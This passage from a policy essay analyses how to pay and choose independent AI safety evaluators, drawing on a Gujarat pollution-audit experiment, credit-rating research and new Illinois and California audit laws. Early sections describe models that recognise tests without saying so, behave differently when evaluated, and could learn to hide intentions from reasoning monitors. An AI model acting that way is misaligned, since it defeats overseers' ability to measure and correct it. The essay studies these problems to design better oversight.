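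Test awareness can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' performance on a test of respecting warnings with their behaviour in similar real programming work. All six did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Attempts succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when it thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions hidden in the text. The researchers caution that they could match tests with real cases only approximately.

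This means a buyer can't correct for test awareness by subtracting a few points from every score. A developer could legitimately complain that it lost a bonus because its model misread the test. A developer could also earn the bonus by training its model to guess what graders want, which might not help real users.

Excluding attempts in which a model mentions being tested won't work either, because a model can recognize a test without saying so. In UK AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*.

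A large bonus for good behaviour could make a model harder to supervise. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly obvious, and that OpenAI had avoided training on the model's written reasoning in ways that might teach it to hide its intentions. If later models showed far fewer signs of misconduct, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. A developer paid for fewer visible signs of misconduct would have a reason to start training on written reasoning in those ways.

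OpenAI combines fixed tests with adversarial audits and monitoring during training and use, rather than relying on scores alone (*How we measure alignment*, 2026). A buyer could use the same mix of methods to decide whether to renew a contract, without basing the price on any one result.

### Safer ways to pay

Keeping most of the fee fixed limits the damage from a bad measure. In the invented programme, instead of paying $440,000 per evaluation, the agency could pay $420,000 for completing the agreed runs and delivering the records, plus $20,000 if a second team can reproduce the main result. The bonus would reward careful documentation whether the model does well or badly.

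However, $20,000 may be too little to change what a large firm does. In theory, a small bonus can also do harm. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor example, where the two kinds of work are perfectly interchangeable, even a tiny bonus moves all the effort to the measured task. Real evaluators are unlikely to respond so strongly, but the agency should still read some reports closely to check for neglected work.

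For red-teaming, the agency can pay for each finding that a second team reproduces. This discourages invented and exaggerated failures, but it favours failures that happen every time. Suppose an attack works once in 50 attempts, which could be serious if thousands of people try it. The second team would have a 33 percent chance of seeing it work in 20 attempts, and would need 149 attempts for a 95 percent chance. The contract should therefore set the second team's number of attempts according to the failure rate that the evaluator claims, and pay more for severe failures than for frequent ones.

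The agency can plant faults to measure the evaluator's performance without relying on the model's score. It could slip 20 records of known misbehaviour into 1,000 records the evaluator must read, or ask the developer to train a copy of the model to misbehave in particular situations. The agency then pays a bonus for the share of planted faults the evaluator finds and deducts money for false alarms, so the evaluator can't profit by reporting everything. The evaluator doesn't earn less when the real model is safe, as it would with a fee per failure.

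The result also gives a rough estimate of how many real faults the evaluator missed. If the evaluator finds 15 of the 20 planted faults, or 75 percent, and 30 real ones, there may be about 40 real faults in total. But with only 20 planted faults, the true detection rate could be from about 53 to 89 percent, which would put the total between 34 and 56.

It also assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. They may be easier to find, since someone had to think of them. An evaluator that learns the agency's style may look for planted faults and neglect everything else. This is the multitask problem again. The agency should vary the faults, keep their number secret and destroy any deliberately damaged copy of a model after the test.

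Random re-testing deters evaluators from doing bad work, provided they can't predict which jobs the agency will check. Suppose an evaluator could save $100,000 by doing an evaluation badly, the agency repeats one evaluation in four, and a repeat exposes bad work 80 percent of the time. The chance of getting caught is 20 percent, so the penalty has to exceed $500,000, which is more than the fee. Losing the rest of the contract may be penalty enough at first, because 40 remaining evaluations at an expected margin of $40,000 each are worth $1.6 million to the evaluator. With 12 left, they are worth only $480,000, which is too little to deter bad work. The agency could hold back part of each earlier payment until the contract ends, though a small firm might struggle to wait for the money.

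The main objection to re-testing is its cost. Repeating 15 of the 60 evaluations at full price would add $6.6 million to a $26.4 million programme. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), which discusses outcome-based pricing for AI services, suggests using the result of a first evaluation to decide whether a deeper inspection is worthwhile. If a first check cost $20,000 for each of the 60 evaluations and led to three full repeats, re-testing would cost about $2.5 million. The agency should choose some of the repeats at random, since an evaluator that knows what triggers a deeper inspection can avoid it.

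Honest evaluators can also fail a re-test, because two competent teams may get different scores from the same model. If an honest result has a 5 percent chance of looking wrong, an honest evaluator whose work is re-tested 15 times has a 54 percent chance of at least one false alarm. After one mismatch, the agency and the evaluator should therefore review the records together, and the agency should end the contract only if the records show that the evaluator skipped work it claimed to have done.

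## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

An evaluator on a fixed fee earns the same for an unfavorable report as for a favorable one. But a developer that chooses its own evaluator can respond to an unfavorable report by hiring someone else next time. In a large experiment in India, pollution auditors reported far more honestly when someone other than the polluter chose and paid them. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it is less clear which mattered most.

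### The value of the next contract

In the invented programme, each developer's models need 12 quarterly evaluations, and the evaluator expects to earn a margin of $40,000 on each. If the developer hires the evaluator one quarter at a time, the 11 evaluations left after the first are worth $440,000 to the evaluator. If a critical first report raises the chance of losing them all by 50 percentage points, the evaluator's expected loss is $220,000, more than five times its margin on that report, whereas an evaluator with no prospect of further work would lose nothing.

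An evaluator with several developers as clients depends less on each one, but developers may avoid a firm known for harsh reports.

This pressure can affect a report even if nobody lies. An evaluator can stop looking for failures a little early, or describe a serious one in mild words. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier work suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If that is right, evaluators who spend months inside a developer are at risk of losing their impartiality whoever pays them.

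### The case for developer payment

A developer that hires its own evaluator can settle access and payment in one contract, which an agency can't do. The developer can also move faster because it doesn't have to follow procurement rules. It also knows which specialists understand its systems.

Charging developers also saves taxpayers money. The invented programme would cost $26.4 million over three years, or about $1.8 million a year for each of the five developers.

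Reputation gives evaluators some reason to be honest. A developer that wants to reassure governments and customers gains little from a report by a firm widely considered lenient. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in a market full of false reports. They expect reputation to work better where there are only a few auditors, as there are for frontier AI. But they add that recent American history suggests even very concentrated markets don't keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight.

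These are good arguments for using developers' money and getting their cooperation, but weaker ones for letting developers choose the evaluator, because a government could collect the same money through a levy and have someone else choose.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside pollution audits of its dirtier factories since 1996. Each plant hires an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air emissions and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify firms that filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, well below the estimated cost of a proper audit, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

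Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 plants for new rules in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
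- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without announcing their visits.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also re-checked some plants under the old rules. The table shows the share of particulate (fine dust and soot) readings from boiler chimneys that fell just below the legal limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it. An auditor who invents a passing result is likely to choose a number in that range because it attracts little attention.

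| Who took the reading | Plants under the old rules | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---:|---:|
| Auditor | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check team | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of particulate readings were over the limit, while the re-checks found 59 percent. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the re-checks. The new rules cut that gap by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 points.

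Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules than at a plant that had hired it. So the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst violations, so plants slightly over the limit had little reason to clean up. The average reduction also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. It falls to 0.11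 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest 1 percent of readings, although they think those readings were genuine.

The researchers tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They call these figures far from definitive.

### Which change made the difference?

The researchers had too few plants to test each part of the new rules separately, but they argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee without any checks can keep the extra money. If the plant still chooses its auditor, re-checks do little to offset what an auditor gains from being known as lenient. And an assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of measurement will still cut corners.

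The accuracy bonus started a year later than the rest of the new rules, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. When the bonus began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but the researchers didn't assign the bonus at random, and something else could have changed at the same time.

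The experiment also did not test a levy, because the researchers raised the money for the central pool and the plants didn't have to pay into it. In a permanent system, companies might resist the levy or seek influence over whoever runs the pool. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and re-checkers might eventually start to collude.

### What carries over to AI

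An AI evaluator that wants repeat work faces similar pressure, and similar remedies apply. But AI evaluation lacks several of the conditions that helped in Gujarat.

First, re-checks were cheap and gave fairly clear results. A second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment, usually within a couple of weeks, and compare its reading with a legal limit. Scores from AI evaluations vary more between competent teams, and most AI risks have no legal limit, so tying auditors' pay to accuracy is riskier.

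The study also had more willing auditors than it needed. In AI, perhaps only a few firms can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and some of those may already work for the developer. Picking at random from two or three firms protects independence much less than picking from 30.

The regulator in Gujarat could also penalize plants. In the year before the study, it cut off water or electricity to about 10 percent of those in the sample. Without a penalty for bad results, the public would still learn more from more honest AI evaluations, but developers might not change anything in response.

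Finally, a new pollution auditor needs little preparation, whereas a new AI evaluator has to learn the developer's systems. Suppose this learning costs $100,000 each time. If each of the five developers keeps one evaluator for three years, the programme pays for it five times. With a new evaluator every year, it pays 15 times, which adds $1 million, or about 4 percent of the $26.4 million price. With a new one every quarter, it pays 60 times, which adds $5.5 million, or 21 percent. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about financial auditors, who have to learn a client's books, and suggest assigning them for longer than a year.

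### Company accounts and credit ratings

Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them, much as developers pay evaluators. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) found a related problem within a single agency that rated complex bundles of debt. Its surveillance team judged them more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

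Neither study assigned agencies to companies at random, so hidden differences between companies could explain part of the results. But both studies' results are consistent with auditors becoming more lenient when they have more income to lose.

American reforms have mostly left the choice of auditor alone. In 2008, New York's attorney general got rating agencies to agree that issuers would pay upfront. This protects an agency from losing its fee over a low rating, but the issuer can still choose a different agency for its next bond. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors of public companies, with power to investigate and fine them. Three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it. The act instead makes the lead partner rotate off an account after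 five years, while the firm can stay. The European Union requires large listed companies to change firms, normally after ten years.

Rotation limits how much future income an auditor can lose by being honest, because the work will end soon. But the auditor's knowledge of the client is lost, and rotation does little about the choice of the next auditor. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when Duflo and colleagues found widespread false reporting, and a firm with a reputation for leniency could move on to another plant.

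For AI evaluations, one non-renewable three-year term may be a better compromise. The evaluator would have time to learn the developer's systems, and neither side could use renewal as a bargaining tool. The developer must also be unable to end the term early because of an unwelcome finding, or the evaluator would have as much to lose by reporting one as before.

### Four ways to hire an evaluator

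| Who hires | Main advantage | Main pressure on the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Quick access, no public money | Keep the client |
| Government agency | The developer can't dismiss the evaluator | Please the agency, which may have its own aims |
| Levy-funded pool that assigns evaluators | Developers pay without choosing | Please whoever runs the pool |
| Insurer | The insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk | Concentrate on losses the policy covers |

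When the government hires the evaluator, it replaces one source of pressure on the evaluator with another. An agency that wants to deploy a model quickly may not welcome unfavorable findings about it. A military buyer may also want the model to refuse fewer requests than a safety evaluator would, as the dispute over "minimal refusal rates" showed. An agency that buys AI for its own use should therefore not choose the evaluator alone.

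A levy-funded pool comes closest to the Gujarat system. The invented programme needs 20 evaluations a year, which cost $8.8 million. Repeating a random 20 percent of them would add four, bringing the total to about $10.6 million, or $2.1 million per developer. The administrator would also need its own budget and the power to make developers grant access. The administrator should set the levy without regard to results, so that a developer couldn't cut its bill by complaining about an evaluator.

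A developer will sometimes have a good reason to object to its assigned evaluator, such as poor security or work for a competitor. The pool's rules could let the developer reject one candidate if it gives a written reason. Letting the developer draw up the shortlist would be worse, because it could leave out every strict evaluator.

An insurer, somewhat like an investor who pays for ratings, has an incentive to find out how risky a model is, because it loses money if it underestimates the risk. But it has no financial stake in damage above the policy limit. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $2 billion of damage and the policy pays at most $50 million. The expected damage is $20 million, but the insurer's expected payout is only $500,000, so it would not pay for as much testing as the full risk warrants. Insurers are also withdrawing from some AI risks, so insurance may not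 be available for the most dangerous models.

### Conflict-of-interest rules for federal contractors

The FAR has rules on organisational conflicts of interest for US agencies that hire an evaluator. A firm has such a conflict when its other work or relationships might bias its advice to the government or give it an unfair advantage over rival bidders. Under the longstanding rules, the contracting officer must look for these conflicts before awarding a contract, and avoid, neutralise or reduce the serious ones. A firm may not assess its own bid, or a competitor's, for the government without safeguards to keep it objective. Senior officials can waive the rules in writing.

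An evaluator that earns most of its income from OpenAI would have a conflict of interest if an agency asked it to compare OpenAI's model with Google's. The agency could exclude the firm, limit it to work where it has no conflict, or have a second team check its results.

These rules are part of the FAR, so they don't automatically bind the parties to an OTA. The procurement ethics rules that still apply to prototype OTAs mainly protect confidential bid information and restrict officials' dealings with bidders. They would not stop an evaluator from testing a developer that is also its largest client. The agency has to prohibit this in the agreement itself. It should also require the evaluator to disclose new work for developers throughout the term, because a conflict can easily arise in the second year of a three-year programme.

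### Illinois requires an audit but lets the developer choose

In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, which requires large developers of frontier models to have an independent audit. The comparable laws in California and New York have no such requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

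Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the developer must retain an auditor every year to check whether the developer complies with the act's requirements for its safety framework. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The developer may pay for the audit, but no payment may depend on the results.

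This rule bans the crudest pressure, such as a bonus for a clean report. But it doesn't appear to stop the developer from hiring a different auditor for each annual audit. In that respect, the Illinois system resembles Gujarat's before the experiment.

The state may also learn less than the regulator in Gujarat did. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but that no state body has an explicit right to see it. An honest auditor can therefore tell the developer about a serious problem without the state learning the details. In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants probably cleaned up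 because they expected the regulator to read the audits and act on them.

Illinois may not remain alone in requiring independent audits. DLA Piper reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act" that would also require them.

### California regulates the auditors

California approved two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. State Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called his, SB 813, a "first-in-the-nation framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. SB 813 sets up a system for recognising qualified assessors but does not require developers to hire one. By then, Illinois had already made audits compulsory.

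The final text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires a state agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating "independent verification organisations". These organisations may charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the results. They must also report relevant changes in their funding sources each year, which would help outsiders spot an assessor that is becoming dependent on one developer.

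The agency must also consider whether an assessor has any "operational or management dependence" on the company. A strict reading could count against Accenture, which relies on Anthropic's programming tool, and even METR, which uses developers' models for free. The agency will need to distinguish the access that every evaluator needs from services that an evaluator couldn't easily replace.

SB 813 gives developers a reason to hire a designated assessor voluntarily. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer that wants an audit mainly for its legal defence may look for the least demanding assessor, so the agency's power to suspend or remove an assessor's designation will matter.

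The second law, AB 1405, sets rules for anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law. From 1 January 2029, they must register with the state. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has the text, which includes these limits:

- An auditor may not audit a company if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a relationship.
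- It may not evaluate its own work, such as a safeguard that it designed for the developer.
- It may not assign anyone who had a significant role in the subject of the audit as the developer's employee during the previous 12 months.
- People working on the audit may not seek or accept a job with the developer until their part in it is over.

Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead.

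The last limit is weaker than in an earlier version of the bill, which would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, a tester can join the developer right after finishing an audit. A tester who hopes for a much higher salary there may not want to offend a future employer. A 12-month ban would reduce that pressure, but it could also discourage talented people from becoming evaluators.

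Registration could be expensive for small firms. The state agency expected a July 2025 version of the registration programme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which is more than the margin on one evaluation in the invented programme. The bill changed a lot after that estimate, and the register covers all kinds of AI audits, so the number of auditors could be much higher and the fees much lower.

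### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

The companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The auditor will assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method. The companies will meet to set the standards themselves, so a developer could help write the standard, choose the auditor and pay for the audit.

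The board committee may be the most useful part for independence. Each company is to designate an independent committee of directors, which receives the auditor's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The committee could also hire the auditor, set its fee and decide whether to renew the contract, as the audit committees of American listed companies already do for financial audits under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The managers responsible for releasing a model would then no longer control the auditor's income. This is still weaker than having an outside body assign the auditor, because directors have a duty to the company.

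The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI also work by invitation. METR's refusal of fees removes the financial pressure, but a developer that dislikes an unpaid evaluator's findings can still end its access, and an evaluator that needs the access for its research may want to avoid that. Accenture could lose both access and income. Anthropic's right to approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before is harder to defend, because it can keep even an honest evaluator's findings from the public.

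Developers could fix some of this without waiting for a levy. They could guarantee access for a fixed term, let the board committee make any decision to end it early, and allow the evaluator to publish the reason if access ends early.
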